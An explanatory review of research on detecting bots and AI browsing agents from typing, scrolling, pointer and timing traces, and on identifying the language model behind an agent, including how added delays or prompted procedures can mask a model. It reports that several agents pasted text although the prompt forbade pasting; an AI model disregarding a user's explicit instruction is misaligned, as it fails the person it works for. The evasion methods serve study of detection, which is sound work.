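$$H(X_n \mid X_1,\dots,X_{n-1}) = H(X_1,\dots,X_n) - H(X_1,\dots,X_{n-1})$$

For example, a bot might alternate between intervals of 50 and 250 milliseconds. Each length occurs half the time, so a single interval has an entropy of 1 bit. A pair of consecutive intervals also has an entropy of 1 bit, because the first determines the second. The difference is 0, so the sequence is completely predictable. The team added a correction for short recordings, because most long patterns occur only once in them, which makes the sequence look more predictable than it is.

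A decision tree classified each visitor's actions in groups of four, and the system labelled the visitor by majority vote across the groups. With 24 groups, or 96 actions, the system caught 97.9% of the bots and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the people. It caught 98.2% of mimic bots and 94.5% of replay bots. With only 16 actions, it caught 70% of all bots, so it was much less effective on short visits.

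The replay result may not hold for replay in general, because the tool reproduced the timing imperfectly and made it more regular than the original, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge. Their test method may also have favoured the system. They divided the data at random into ten parts for training and testing, and do not mention keeping each visitor's actions together. Every action carried its visitor's timing entropy, so if one bot's actions fell into both the training and test sets, the tree could have identified that bot by its entropy value.

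### Combining logs with mouse movement

Iliou and colleagues tested whether they could use logs and mouse data together to detect bots that imitated people. They filled a website with Wikipedia pages and wrote two kinds of bot. "Moderate" bots picked links at random and moved to them in straight lines, without waiting between pages. "Advanced" bots favoured links on the same topic and, on 80% of pages, imitated reading by sweeping the pointer back and forth across the text. The time they spent depended on the page's length.

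One classifier used the log features. The other turned the pointer's path on each page into a grid showing where it had been and how long it had stayed at each point, and fed that to a neural network designed for images. The grid did not preserve the order in which the pointer visited the points. Each classifier gave a score from 0 (human) to 1 (bot), and the team combined the two scores as follows:

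$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} m & \text{if } m \ge 0.7 \text{ or } m \le 0.3 \\ \tfrac{1}{2}(m + w) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is the mouse score and $w$ is the log score. The rule uses the log score only when the mouse score is unclear. A mouse score of 0.6 and a log score of 0.3 average to 0.45, which is below the cut-off of 0.5, so the system labels the visitor human.

| Method | Accuracy, moderate bots | Accuracy, advanced bots |
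|---|---|---|
| Logs only | 90% | 87% |
| Mouse only | 100% | 93% |
| Bot if either classifier flags it | 97% | 90% |
| Average of the two scores | 100% | 97% |
| Combined rule above | 100% | 100% |

Each test had only 30 sessions, so one error changes the accuracy by more than three percentage points. The researchers had also produced all the human sessions themselves. In a second experiment, they recruited 28 other people and never used data from the same person for both training and testing. The combined rule was not significantly better than the mouse classifier against the advanced bots alone, but it did help when the team mixed the two kinds of bot.

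The new visitors' behaviour varied more than the researchers' had. This made the bots easier to detect, because the bots resembled one another more than they resembled people. They were similar because the experiment designed every advanced bot to follow the same procedure. A detector trained on these bots might do much worse against bots written by someone else.

### Training on synthetic movement

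BeCAPTCHA-Mouse addressed the shortage of varied bot data by generating artificial mouse movements. Acien and colleagues took more than 5,000 human movements from an existing dataset, in which 58 people had clicked eight buttons in a fixed order, and created about 10,000 artificial ones. Half came from formulas that combined three path shapes with three speed profiles. The other half came from a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces fakes and the other classifies examples as real or fake.

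The detector described each movement with 37 numbers. One was the number of strokes. The other 36 were the maximum, minimum and mean of six lognormal stroke parameters, calculated separately for each half of the movement. The six parameters were the four in the formula above and the stroke's starting and ending angles. The team compared these features with six simpler ones from related work by Chu and others, including duration, average speed and path efficiency.

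| Features | Trained on human movements only | Trained on human and synthetic movements |
|---|---|---|
| Six simple features | 66.3% | 96.6% |
| 37 stroke features | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Both | 59.9% | 98.2% |

The figures are the detector's accuracies, which rose when it had examples of bots. The simple features did better than the stroke features on their own, but with synthetic training data the combination did best. A different classifier, a random forest, reached 98.7% with both sets of features, using only the movement between two clicks. Short movements were harder to classify because they contain less acceleration and correction.

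The test movements came from the same generators as the training movements, so 98.7% is an optimistic figure for unfamiliar bots. In a harder test, detectors trained only on the neural network's fakes had to recognise the ones made from formulas. The largest of these detectors reached 89.9% accuracy and the smallest 56.8%, close to guessing. The neural network's movements looked very realistic to the researchers, but the random forest detected them slightly more often than the ones made from formulas. *BeCAPTCHA-Type* (DeAlcala, Morales and colleagues, 2023) later applied the same idea to typing, using a dataset of 136 million keystroke events.

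### Assumptions that browsing agents break

These studies all divided visitors into people and bots. Lugoloobi and colleagues note that earlier work on behavioural traces typically made only this distinction. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* that browsing agents need a separate class. A two-class detector must label an agent as either a person or a bot, and several of the two-class detectors they trained labelled many agents as human.

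The researchers also assumed that bots do not understand the page. Chu and colleagues had to adapt their mimic bot to the blog's layout, because the same movement could land inside the comment form on one page and outside it on another. Iliou and colleagues' advanced bots moved the pointer over text that they did not process. A browsing agent finds the form by observing the page and chooses links by their content. It may therefore visit pages in a similar order to a person with the same goal, which would make log features based on page order less useful for detecting it.

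Repetition is also less reliable as a sign of automation, because an agent's route depends on the user's request and on what it finds along the way. Even two runs of the same task can differ, because language models usually choose their output partly at random.

An AI agent is not always fast. It pauses between turns for a time that varies with the length of the model's output and the load on the model's servers. These pauses lower the request rate and make the intervals between requests less regular, so an agent may pass tests designed to detect bots that run on a timer. The pauses may still differ from a person's. Choudhary and colleagues expected agents' intervals to fall into two distinct groups, one below a second and one above.

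The physical features depend less on the model than on the harness. A person's hand has to speed up, slow down and correct its aim when moving a pointer, but software doesn't. A harness that moves the pointer directly to its target therefore produces no human speed profile, however sensible the choice of target. Missing movement doesn't prove that a visitor is an agent, though, since people who use touchscreens or navigate by keyboard may not move a pointer either.

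A detector trained only on human behaviour could in principle flag agents without being trained on them, because it detects anything that does not resemble that behaviour. But such detectors were only 60% to 66% accurate in the BeCAPTCHA-Mouse tests. The accurate detectors in those tests were trained on examples of the bots they faced, and there were no agent sessions to train on before browsing agents existed.

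## Experiments comparing agents and people on the same pages

In a study published in May 2026, Wang and colleagues recorded the agent sessions that earlier researchers lacked. They gave seven browsing agents and 56 students the same tasks on the same website, then trained a classifier, FP-Agent, to tell the agents apart from one another and from the students.

The website was a honey site with separate secret paths for its visitors, each containing a random ten-character string. Requests for any other path returned a 404 error, so passing crawlers could not contaminate the data. The pages ran FingerprintJS, a popular open-source library that reads browser attributes, and the team's own script, which recorded typing, scrolling and pointer events.

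Each visitor did three tasks: book a flight from San Francisco to New York through a form with text boxes, a date picker and drop-down menus; search a shop for keyboards, filter for prices under $50 and put the first three results in the cart; and read a forum thread about AI chatbots and post a summary. The forum prompt told agents to type the summary rather than paste it.

Five agents ran on the team's own computers (a MacBook Air, a Windows laptop and an Ubuntu desktop): OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's browser Comet, and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Meta's Manus ran in the cloud. The team ran 1,000 trials of each agent, split equally between the tasks. All seven could complete every task, usually within three minutes, although Skyvern took up to ten minutes to book a flight. The students did each task three times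 on their own computers. That should give 504 sessions, though Wang and colleagues report 546.

The team described each session with 418 browser features and 50 behavioural ones: 24 for the mouse, 16 for typing and 10 for scrolling. If a session had no data for a feature, such as typing speed when the visitor pressed no keys, they set that feature to −1. FP-Agent uses XGBoost, a method that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The team trained it on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the other 20%.

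| Features | F1, agents only | F1, agents and people |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0.7969 | 0.8223 |
| Behaviour | 0.9993 | 0.9994 |
| Both | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

The test set had about 1,500 sessions, so an F1 of 0.9994 corresponds to roughly one mistake.

The browser features did worse because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude had identical browser fingerprints on the MacBook. The team tested Atlas only on that machine, so all its sessions had this fingerprint, compared with half of Claude's. FP-Agent labelled every session with the fingerprint as Atlas, which produces the fewest errors when a classifier must assign them all the same label. The other four agents were easier to identify. Skyvern replaced some of the MacBook's attributes, reporting a New York time zone when the computer was set to Los Angeles. Manus nearly always reported a Linux machine with six processor cores, 4 GB of memory and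 no installed fonts.

No student had the same browser fingerprint as an agent, but Wang and colleagues warn against concluding much from this, because the students used different computers from the agents. The score of 0.82 is therefore weak evidence of how well a site could distinguish an extension agent from its user, since the two share a browser.

### How agents enter text

Agents entered text by pasting it, setting the value of the text box directly, or pressing a key for each character. Whether a paste event occurred was the most useful behavioural feature for the combined classifier.

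ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text, even in the forum task, where the prompt forbade pasting. ChatGPT Agent used Ctrl+V even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. On the MacBook, Atlas and Comet appeared to trigger the paste event from code, without pressing any keys. On Windows, Comet first pressed Ctrl+A to select any text already in the box, and held the keys down for an average of 3 milliseconds.

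Claude normally set a text field's value directly, which produced a change event but no keystrokes. In the forum task, it followed the instruction to type and was the only agent to switch methods. A behavioural fingerprint can therefore depend on the wording of the user's request.

Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed keys. The table gives average times in milliseconds.

| Visitor | Time each key stayed down | Gap before the next key |
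|---|---|---|
| Students | 97.5 | 120.4 |
| Manus | 52.9 | 1.4 |
| Skyvern | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Browser Use | 10.2 | 5.3 |
| Claude, when told to type | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The gap is the time between releasing one key and pressing the next, as in *TypeNet* (2020), which describes a system that recognises people by their typing. Adding the two columns gives the average time from one key press to the next: 218 milliseconds for the students, 54 for Manus and 1.5 for Claude.

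Other studies of human typing suggest that the students were not unusually slow. *KeySense* (2026) analyses data from people typing with ten fingers on a touchscreen. Their median press-to-press time was about 240 milliseconds, and very few times were under 100. But human timing varies with the device. *Insights from BB-MAS* (2019) compares the same people on different devices and gives average hold times for the letter "i" of 119 milliseconds on a desktop computer, 85 on a phone and 71 on a tablet. Manus's hold time of 53 milliseconds is not far below the tablet figure, so it would be weak evidence of automation on its own. Its gap of 1.4 milliseconds is much further from human typing.

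For the two open-source agents, the team could compare these measurements with the code. Skyvern's code inserts all but the last 20 characters of a text directly, then types those 20 with a gap of 10 milliseconds between keys, which matches the measured 9.5. Browser Use's code sets a hold time of 1 millisecond and a gap of 18, but the page recorded 10.2 and 5.3. Wang and colleagues think the browser queued the key events while it was busy displaying text, then processed them in bursts. If so, the timings depend partly on the browser and computer, and the same version of Browser Use might have a different typing fingerprint on a slower machine.

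The students and the agents pressed backspace and delete at comparable rates, so counting corrections was of limited use for telling them apart. These keys made up 7% of Manus's keystrokes and 2% of Skyvern's. Manus pressed delete before it entered anything, apparently to clear the box. Skyvern repeatedly typed a text, deleted all of it and typed another version with the same meaning, perhaps because it was trying out several suggestions from its language model. A person is more likely to delete a few letters in the middle of a word. FP-Agent's features count deletions but do not record where they occur, so they do not capture this difference.

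Browser Use clears each text box before typing in it, which triggers an extra input event and an extra change event. On the flight form, which has many text boxes, it produced about twice as many change events as the other agents.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), by a different team, supports some of these findings. It tested commercial agents on an online survey in February 2026. Perplexity's agent triggered paste events, while Claude's triggered neither paste nor keyboard events, although the page still recorded other activity, such as mouse movement. When the researchers disabled pasting, Perplexity's agent got stuck and completed none of its 30 attempts, whereas Claude's completed 18 of 30.

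The same researchers found that pasting alone is poor evidence of an agent. They had earlier given the survey to people recruited online, and 30.7% of the responses involved at least one copy or paste. Some of these people had probably pasted answers from a chatbot, but they were still operating the browser themselves. A human session can also involve no typing when the browser fills in a saved name and address.

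### What a page receives when a visitor enters "AI"

The table lists, in order, the main events when a student, an agent that pastes and an agent that presses keys each enter "AI" in an empty text box. Times are in milliseconds from the first key press and use the averages above. The table omits the Shift key. It gives no times for ChatGPT Agent because the study's averages are not enough to work out when each event occurs.

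| Student | ChatGPT Agent | Manus |
|---|---|---|
| 0: keydown A, input | keydown Ctrl | 0: keydown A, input |
| 97: keyup A | keydown V | 53: keyup A |
| 218: keydown I, input | paste, input | 54: keydown I, input |
| 315: keyup I | keyup V | 107: keyup I |
| On leaving the box: change | keyup Ctrl | On leaving the box: change |
| | On leaving the box: change | |

The student and Manus produce the same events in the same order, so only the timing distinguishes them. ChatGPT Agent produces a paste event and a single input event, and would do the same for a 500-character text. Claude's normal method would produce only the change event.

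The difference in timing grows with the length of the text. If each of $n$ keys stays down for a time $h$ and the gap between keys is $g$, then the time from the first press to the last release is

$$T = nh + (n-1)g$$

At these speeds, the average student would take 1.84 seconds to type the nine letters of "keyboards", Manus 0.49 seconds and Browser Use 0.13 seconds. Claude, when told to type, would take about 0.013 seconds.

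Real typing is less regular than it appears in the student's column. The gaps between the students' keystrokes had a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds, compared with less than 1 millisecond for each agent in the latency table. The students also often pressed one key before releasing the previous one, so the page received, for example, keydown A, keydown I, keyup A, keyup I. FP-Agent has no feature for this overlap, though one could help identify agents that developers had slowed to average human timings.

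### Scrolling

Wang and colleagues grouped scroll events into bursts and measured how long each burst lasted and how far it moved the page. When a person turns a mouse wheel or swipes a trackpad, the page usually moves through many intermediate positions. The agents moved it in discrete jumps that followed two patterns.

Skyvern and Manus mostly jumped straight to the part of the page they needed. Many of their scroll bursts lasted 0 milliseconds and covered the same few distances across trials. This fits an agent that reads the DOM. Skyvern uses Playwright, which by default can bring an element into view instantly.

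Atlas, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent scrolled in several shorter bursts, which fits an agent that works from screenshots. Browser Use showed both patterns. The link between scrolling and how an agent reads the page is partly a guess, because the team could not inspect the commercial agents' code.

The students' bursts generally lasted longer and covered more distance than the agents'. The team measured such differences with the rank-biserial correlation. If $X$ is a value from one group and $Y$ a value from the other, both picked at random, then

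$$r = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y)$$

An $r$ of 1 means that every value in the first group is higher than every value in the second, and 0 means that neither group tends to be higher. When the lengths of students' scroll bursts were compared with those of most agents, $r$ was 0.67, so, ignoring ties, the student's burst would be longer in about five out of six random pairs of one student burst and one agent burst. The length of one burst is therefore much weaker evidence than the gaps between keystrokes, for which $r$ was 1.00. ChatGPT Agent's bursts, however, were longer on average than the students' in both time and distance, so a rule that treated all short scrolls as automated would miss it.

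### Pointing

Students and agents differed most clearly in how they moved the pointer. A student's pointer produced many mousemove events as it crossed the page. The agents produced one mousemove at the place they were about to click, followed immediately by mousedown and mouseup. If an agent clicked a search box at the top left and then a button at the bottom right, the page received no events from the space between them.

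The range of curvature in mouse movements was the second most useful behavioural feature. A single point has no curvature, so this feature may have shown little more than whether the pointer followed a path. Older detectors needed more detail because the bots they faced moved the pointer along paths. None of the seven agents moved the pointer along a smooth artificial curve, which would be a harder test for FP-Agent.

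Some agents move the pointer along a path instead of making it jump. Kang and colleagues recorded pointer paths of more than 150 pixels, and 40 to 70 key presses, from agents built on the computer-use models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

### New tasks and new people

FP-Agent's near-perfect score is less impressive because its training and test sets both included sessions from the same three computers, cloud services and students. If the split was random, almost no student in the test set would have been new to the classifier. For a student with one session in the test set, the chance that the other eight were also there is about $0.2^8$, or less than three in a million.

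Wang and colleagues trained FP-Agent on two tasks and tested it on the third to find out how much the result depended on having seen the task in training.

| Task left out of training | F1, behaviour only | F1, behaviour and browser |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Behaviour alone now scored lower than the 0.82 that browser features had achieved in the main test. One reason is that the number of input and change events depends on how many text boxes a page has, and the flight form has far more than the shop. Another is that Claude pressed keys only in the forum task, so a classifier trained on the other two tasks had no examples of Claude doing so.

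Wang and colleagues describe the drop in the combined score as negligible. But the browser features came from the same machines in training and testing, so FP-Agent could use them to identify many agents by their computers, whatever the task. These features would help less on computers absent from the training data. The team did not test FP-Agent on such computers, although an agent that runs on a customer's own laptop would usually be on one.

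The held-out scores average over all eight classes, so they do not show whether FP-Agent misclassified agents as people or as other agents. A site operator who only needs to know whether a visitor is a person would care much more about agents misclassified as people. The missing pointer path and the very short gaps between keystrokes should distinguish most of these agents from people on any task, so I expect many of the errors to be between agents.

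Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, ran a smaller experiment that supports this. Twelve people, several scripted bots and three agents searched a test shopping site for Wi-Fi adapters, a USB drive and wireless mice. The agents were Browser Use, OpenAI's Codex using screenshots, and a language model connected to Playwright. Some of the bots used agent software to pass as agents. The researchers trained four types of classifier on eight of the people and two of the tasks, then tested them on the other four people and the remaining task. They rotated the tasks so that each was left out once.

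All four classifiers recognised all 24 human test visits, and every error mixed up a bot and an agent. The best classifier, a random forest, labelled all 600 test visits correctly. The two weakest labelled 46 and 47 of the 360 bot visits as agents, and all their errors came when wireless mice were the unfamiliar task. The number and kinds of actions on the page contributed most to the scores, followed by timing.

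The human result comes from 24 visits by only four people. Even if those visits were independent, a classifier with a true error rate of nearly 12% would make no errors on them about one time in 20. The test also used the same bots and agents as training, so it does not show how well the classifier handles unfamiliar agents. FP-Agent is also a closed-set classifier and has the same limitation.

The perfect combined score in the main FP-Agent test calls for similar caution. About 109 of the test sessions were human, and finding no errors among them is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.7%, again if the sessions are independent. On a site where agents are rare, a 2.7% error rate could produce more false alarms than correct detections.

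The sample was also narrow, since all the students were undergraduates at one university. The experiment provides little evidence of how often FP-Agent would mistake people who rarely move a pointer, such as screen-reader users, for agents.

The agents may change too. Wang and colleagues saw no sign that the agents were trying to evade detection by default, and they expect the differences to shrink if developers make agents behave more like people. A developer could easily replace the hard-coded delays in Skyvern and Browser Use with longer, more varied ones. The team has released its code and data, so other researchers can add newer agents or divide the sessions more strictly.

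### How long a verdict takes

A shop that wants to stop an agent from buying something must detect it before it reaches the checkout. Wang and colleagues tested how quickly FP-Agent could detect agents by limiting it to the first 5 seconds of behaviour, then 10 seconds and so on up to 180, measured from the visitor's first recorded action.

The browser-only score stayed the same throughout a visit because browser features are available as soon as the page loads and do not change. The behaviour-only score stopped improving after about three minutes, and the combined score after about one. Most agents finished their tasks within three minutes, so a behaviour-only detector would often reach its best score only after the agent had finished.

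A simple visit may also end in less than a minute. In Xu and Li's experiment, the median time between the first and last request was 44 seconds for agents and 39 for people. A site could act sooner with less certainty, perhaps by asking the visitor for extra confirmation instead of blocking them. The timing test used familiar tasks and agents, so a site with different pages might need longer.

### The Cloudflare test

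Wang and colleagues also tested the seven agents against an existing defence, Cloudflare's free bot protection. They put their site behind it and turned on both of its controls for AI traffic. One lets a site owner choose which AI crawlers and assistants to block, and the other blocks AI bots with a single switch. The team then asked each agent to do the three tasks.

Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed the tasks. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User, but these came from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, not from the browsers that Claude and Comet were operating. It blocked some requests labelled ChatGPT-User too, but ChatGPT Agent still completed the tasks.

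The result shows that site owners should not expect Cloudflare's free controls to stop AI browsing agents. It is weaker evidence that FP-Agent is the better detector, because FP-Agent was trained on sessions from all seven agents and only had to label recordings. Cloudflare had to classify live visitors on a site for which it had no labelled data, and its free controls mainly target bots that declare themselves. The team did not test Cloudflare's paid products.

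On 13 July 2026, about ten weeks after the FP-Agent study, Cloudflare began releasing Precursor, a system that adds behavioural detection to its existing tools, according to its *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026). Elmore and Wolters explain in *Introducing Precursor* that the system inserts a script into a site's pages and records pointer movement, the timing of key presses, and changes in which part of the page is active. It does not record which keys the visitor presses.

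Precursor gathers this evidence over the whole session, so a bot cannot clear its record by reloading the page. It also compares different kinds of event, for example by checking that keyboard events occur only when a text box is active. Precursor is part of Cloudflare's Enterprise Bot Management, but the company made it free until its general release. Elmore and Wolters give the example of an automation tool that moves the pointer in perfectly straight lines, but they report no detection rates for particular browsing agents.

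## Experiments identifying the language model behind an agent

FP-Agent identified agent products, whereas Lugoloobi and colleagues tested 14 language models in the same harness. Their study also appeared in May 2026 and has since been revised. It included no human sessions, so it could not measure how often the classifier would mistake a person for an agent.

The researchers reached five of the models over the internet: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite. They ran the other nine on their own hardware: two models from each of the Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5, GLM-4.6V and Gemma 4 series, plus UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained specifically to operate user interfaces.

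The harness was Midscene.js, which gives the model a screenshot and turns its answer into Playwright commands. Every session started in a fresh browser with a 1280 by 768 pixel window and stopped after 300 seconds or 40 planning rounds if the agent had not finished.

The team took tasks from four existing test collections and ran them on the live Wikipedia and Amazon sites. 2WikiMultiHop and FRAMES contain questions that require facts from several articles. In WebShop and DeepShop, the agent must find a product that fits a description and add it to the cart. DeepShop supplied 150 tasks and the others 300 each. Every model attempted every task once, for a total of 14,700 sessions. The team used half the tasks for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing, so no test task appeared in training.

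### From a session to 41 numbers

Each session produces a trace $\tau$, the sequence of observations, actions and time gaps. A function $\phi$ reduces the trace to a list of features, and a classifier $f$ uses them to choose a model $\hat m$ from the set $\mathcal{M}$ of known models:

$$\hat m = f(\phi(\tau)), \qquad \hat m \in \mathcal{M}$$

With 14 models in $\mathcal{M}$, random guessing is right about 7% of the time.

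The team does not run Wikipedia or Amazon, so it used its own browser to insert a recording script into each page. The script logged clicks, key presses, scrolls, navigation, page exits and the moments when a text box became active. It did not record pointer movement. The 41 features fall into seven groups.

| Group | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of activity | 8 | clicks, scrolls, pages visited |
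| Overall timing | 8 | time to first action, mean and spread of the inter-event intervals |
| Timing by type of action | 7 | mean time between clicks, longest stay on a page |
| Scrolling | 4 | greatest depth, changes of direction |
| Position and target of clicks | 6 | horizontal and vertical spread, share of clicks on links |
| Navigation | 7 | use of the back button, key presses per page |
| Leaving a page | 1 | average scroll depth on exit |

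To illustrate the timing features with a simplified session, suppose an agent clicks a search box, waits 4 seconds, presses four keys 10 milliseconds apart, waits 6 seconds and clicks a result. The five intervals are 4, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 6 seconds. The median, 10 milliseconds, reflects how fast the harness types. The mean, about 2 seconds, and the standard deviation, about 2.5 seconds, depend mostly on the two long pauses, when the model is generating its next action.

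A real website could calculate nearly all these features. It would have to measure time from when its first page loaded, because it cannot observe when the user gave the agent its task. It would also have to link the pages of a visit into one session. Both steps would be harder in practice than they were in the experiment.

### How accurate the classifier was

The team tried five types of classifier. XGBoost, which FP-Agent also used, had the highest average score on every task set. The table gives the XGBoost results.

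| Task set | Site | Macro-F1 | Highest F1 for one model | Lowest F1 for one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHop | Wikipedia | 0.79 | 0.96 (Seed 2.0 Lite) | 0.64 (Qwen3.5-9B) |
| FRAMES | Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.97 (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.53 (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| WebShop | Amazon | 0.74 | 0.93 (Seed 2.0 Lite) | 0.45 (GLM-4.6V-Flash) |
| DeepShop | Amazon | 0.73 | 0.88 (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.58 (Gemma 4 26B) |

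The study's headline figure, "up to 96% F1", is the score for Seed 2.0 Lite on 2WikiMultiHop. The introduction also gives 96% as a macro-F1 across all 14 models, but the detailed results contradict this. The macro-F1 of 0.73 to 0.79, about ten times the chance level, better reflects how well the method works on a typical model.

The scores for single models are less certain than the averages, because each is based on 75 test sessions, or 38 for DeepShop. These scores also varied between task sets. GPT-5.4 scored 0.92 on 2WikiMultiHop but 0.68 on DeepShop.

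The classifier sometimes confused closely related models. On FRAMES, it identified the two Qwen3-VL models with F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.81, but their family with an F1 of 0.95. Grouping models by family did not help everywhere, and the average score across all ten families was only one to about three points higher than across the 14 separate models.

### Events and candidates

The classifier needed a fairly long record of events. The team trained it on complete sessions and tested it on only the first few events of each test session. The results are averages over the four task sets.

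| Events observed | Macro-F1 | Models with an F1 of at least 0.5, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 13.0 |
| All | 0.75 | 13.8 |

One action can produce many events. If the harness presses each key separately, typing "wireless mouse" produces 14 keydown events, so 100 events may cover only a few of the model's decisions. The low scores at the start may also be partly due to the test, because the classifier had learned from complete sessions, and features such as the number of clicks and the total duration are much smaller in a session cut off after ten events. A site that wanted an early answer might do better with a separate classifier trained on short records.

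Identification also becomes less accurate as the number of candidate models grows. On 2WikiMultiHop, macro-F1 was 0.97 with two candidates, 0.88 with six, 0.81 with ten and 0.78 with all 14. On WebShop it fell from 0.96 to 0.74. The score was still declining slowly at 14, and a public website could receive visits from many more models than that, including several versions of each.

Updating the classifier is quick once the sessions have been collected. Training it on all 14 models took about three seconds, and it came close to its best score with fewer than a third of the training sessions, or about 50 per model on the three larger task sets. Running the agents takes most of the time and money. The team spent $2,890 on the models it reached over the internet, and collecting all the sessions took about three days.

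### Pauses, clicks and attempts to hide them

Lugoloobi and colleagues used SHAP values to measure how much each feature contributed to each of the classifier's predictions. On 2WikiMultiHop, timing distinguished the models more than their actions on the page did. The largest contributions came from the variability of the intervals between events, the average time between clicks and the time before the first action.

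An agent's developer might try to disguise the model by adding random delays between actions. In an experiment that added such delays, the original classifier's macro-F1 dropped sharply as the delays grew, but a classifier trained on delayed sessions recovered most of the original accuracy.

Some simple statistics explain why. Suppose a model's natural pauses have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the harness adds an independent delay that is equally likely to take any value from 0 to $D$ seconds. The observed pauses then have

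$$\text{mean} = \mu + \frac{D}{2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \sigma^2 + \frac{D^2}{12}$$

If two models pause for an average of 4 and 6 seconds and $D$ is 5, the delay raises these averages to 6.5 and 8.5 seconds. A classifier trained on the original sessions would probably mistake the faster model for the slower one, because 6.5 is close to 6. But the averages still differ by 2 seconds, and a classifier trained on delayed sessions can use that difference. The delay adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 seconds per pause, but averaging over 20 pauses reduces it to about 0.3 seconds.

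The retrained classifier also relied more on actions. Its important features included how widely clicks were spread across the screen, the share of clicks that landed on links, and the share of key presses that were Enter, Tab, Backspace and similar keys rather than characters. A developer who wanted to hide the model would have to disguise these patterns as well.

As a second defence, the team added a fixed browsing procedure to the prompt for the WebShop tasks. They instructed the agent to start with one short search, look at the results in order, check the product pages, avoid going back unnecessarily, take one action at a time and stop once the best product was in the cart. This test used four models and a different harness, Browser Use. The procedure cut the original classifier's macro-F1 from 0.92 to 0.44, where chance is 0.25, but retraining on sessions that followed the procedure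 raised it to 0.96. The procedure may have made the models slightly easier to identify by reducing the variation between sessions of the same model. A classifier trained on an equal mix of sessions from both prompts scored 0.89 on the original prompt and 0.91 on the one with the procedure.

Both defences would work best against a site that does not know about them or cannot collect matching sessions. A stronger defence might be to make the harness wait until a fixed time has passed since the last action, so that every model appears equally slow. This would remove most differences in average pause, but every agent would run at the speed of the slowest model. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test a harness that standardised timing or click positions.

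### Whether the timing belongs to the model

The length of a pause depends on the model and on the hardware and workload of the computer running it. The team collected its data only once, so a busy server during one batch of sessions could have affected the training and test sessions in the same way and made a model look more distinctive than it is.

One experiment provides some evidence against this explanation. The team ran three open-weight models on two inference engines (programs that load a model and generate its output), vLLM and SGLang. A classifier trained on sessions from one engine and tested on the other had a macro-F1 of 0.83 to 0.84, where chance is 0.33. It scored 0.80 to 0.85 with timing features alone and 0.70 to 0.73 with no timing features, so the models were recognisable by their actions alone, though less reliably.

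The inference engine made a difference, since scores rose to between 0.94 and 0.97 when the training data included both inference engines. The experiment covered only three models and did not vary the type of graphics processor or the server location, either of which could change the pauses more than a new inference engine does.

### Other tasks, other websites, another harness

The results so far come from classifiers trained on the same kind of task as the test sessions. The next table compares them with classifiers trained on the other task set from the same website, or on both sets. All figures are macro-F1.

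| Tested on | Trained on the same task set | Trained on the site's other task set | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHop | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| FRAMES | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| WebShop | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| DeepShop | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Classifiers transferred even less well between websites. Those trained on both Wikipedia task sets scored 0.30 on Amazon, and those trained on Amazon scored 0.26 on Wikipedia. Both scores are about four times chance, so some of each model's behaviour carries over, but not enough to identify a visitor with any confidence.

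This matters less to the owner of one large website, who can run agents on that site and train on a mixture of tasks, than to a security company that wants a single classifier for thousands of customers. The company might need sessions from each site, or at least from each kind of site.

Qwen3.5-27B's results are hard to explain as a stable habit. It was the easiest model to identify on FRAMES, with an F1 of 0.97, and it scored 0.91 on 2WikiMultiHop. Both task sets involve answering questions from Wikipedia. Yet when the classifier was trained on one set and tested on the other, the model's F1 was 0.02 or lower, so the classifier almost never recognised it. The model's sessions must have differed greatly between the two sets, perhaps because the questions led it to browse differently or because the server was running at a different speed.

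Changing the harness had an even larger effect. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran six of the models in Browser Use, set up to provide HTML text as well as screenshots, and repeated the test on two task sets.

| Trained on | 2WikiMultiHop, tested on Midscene.js | 2WikiMultiHop, tested on Browser Use | WebShop, tested on Midscene.js | WebShop, tested on Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midscene.js | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
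| Browser Use | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Random guessing among six models would give a macro-F1 of about 0.17. Some scores are lower because a classifier tested on unfamiliar data may put most sessions in one or two classes. If it gave every session the same label, its macro-F1 would be only about 0.05.

The models were about as easy to identify in one harness as in the other, so the result is not specific to Midscene.js. But a classifier trained on one harness was useless on the other. The two harnesses give the model different information and produce different events on the page, and the experiment does not show which of these differences caused the failure.

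Training on both harnesses restored most of the accuracy. A site could therefore identify models in harnesses it has studied, perhaps by first recognising the agent product and then applying a classifier trained on it. The model behind an agent in a private, custom-built harness would be much harder to identify, even if the model were common.

### Models the classifier has never seen

Lugoloobi and colleagues ran an open-set test in which they left out one model at a time. The AUROC was above 0.60 (0.5 is chance) for most models, and the highest was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on 2WikiMultiHop.

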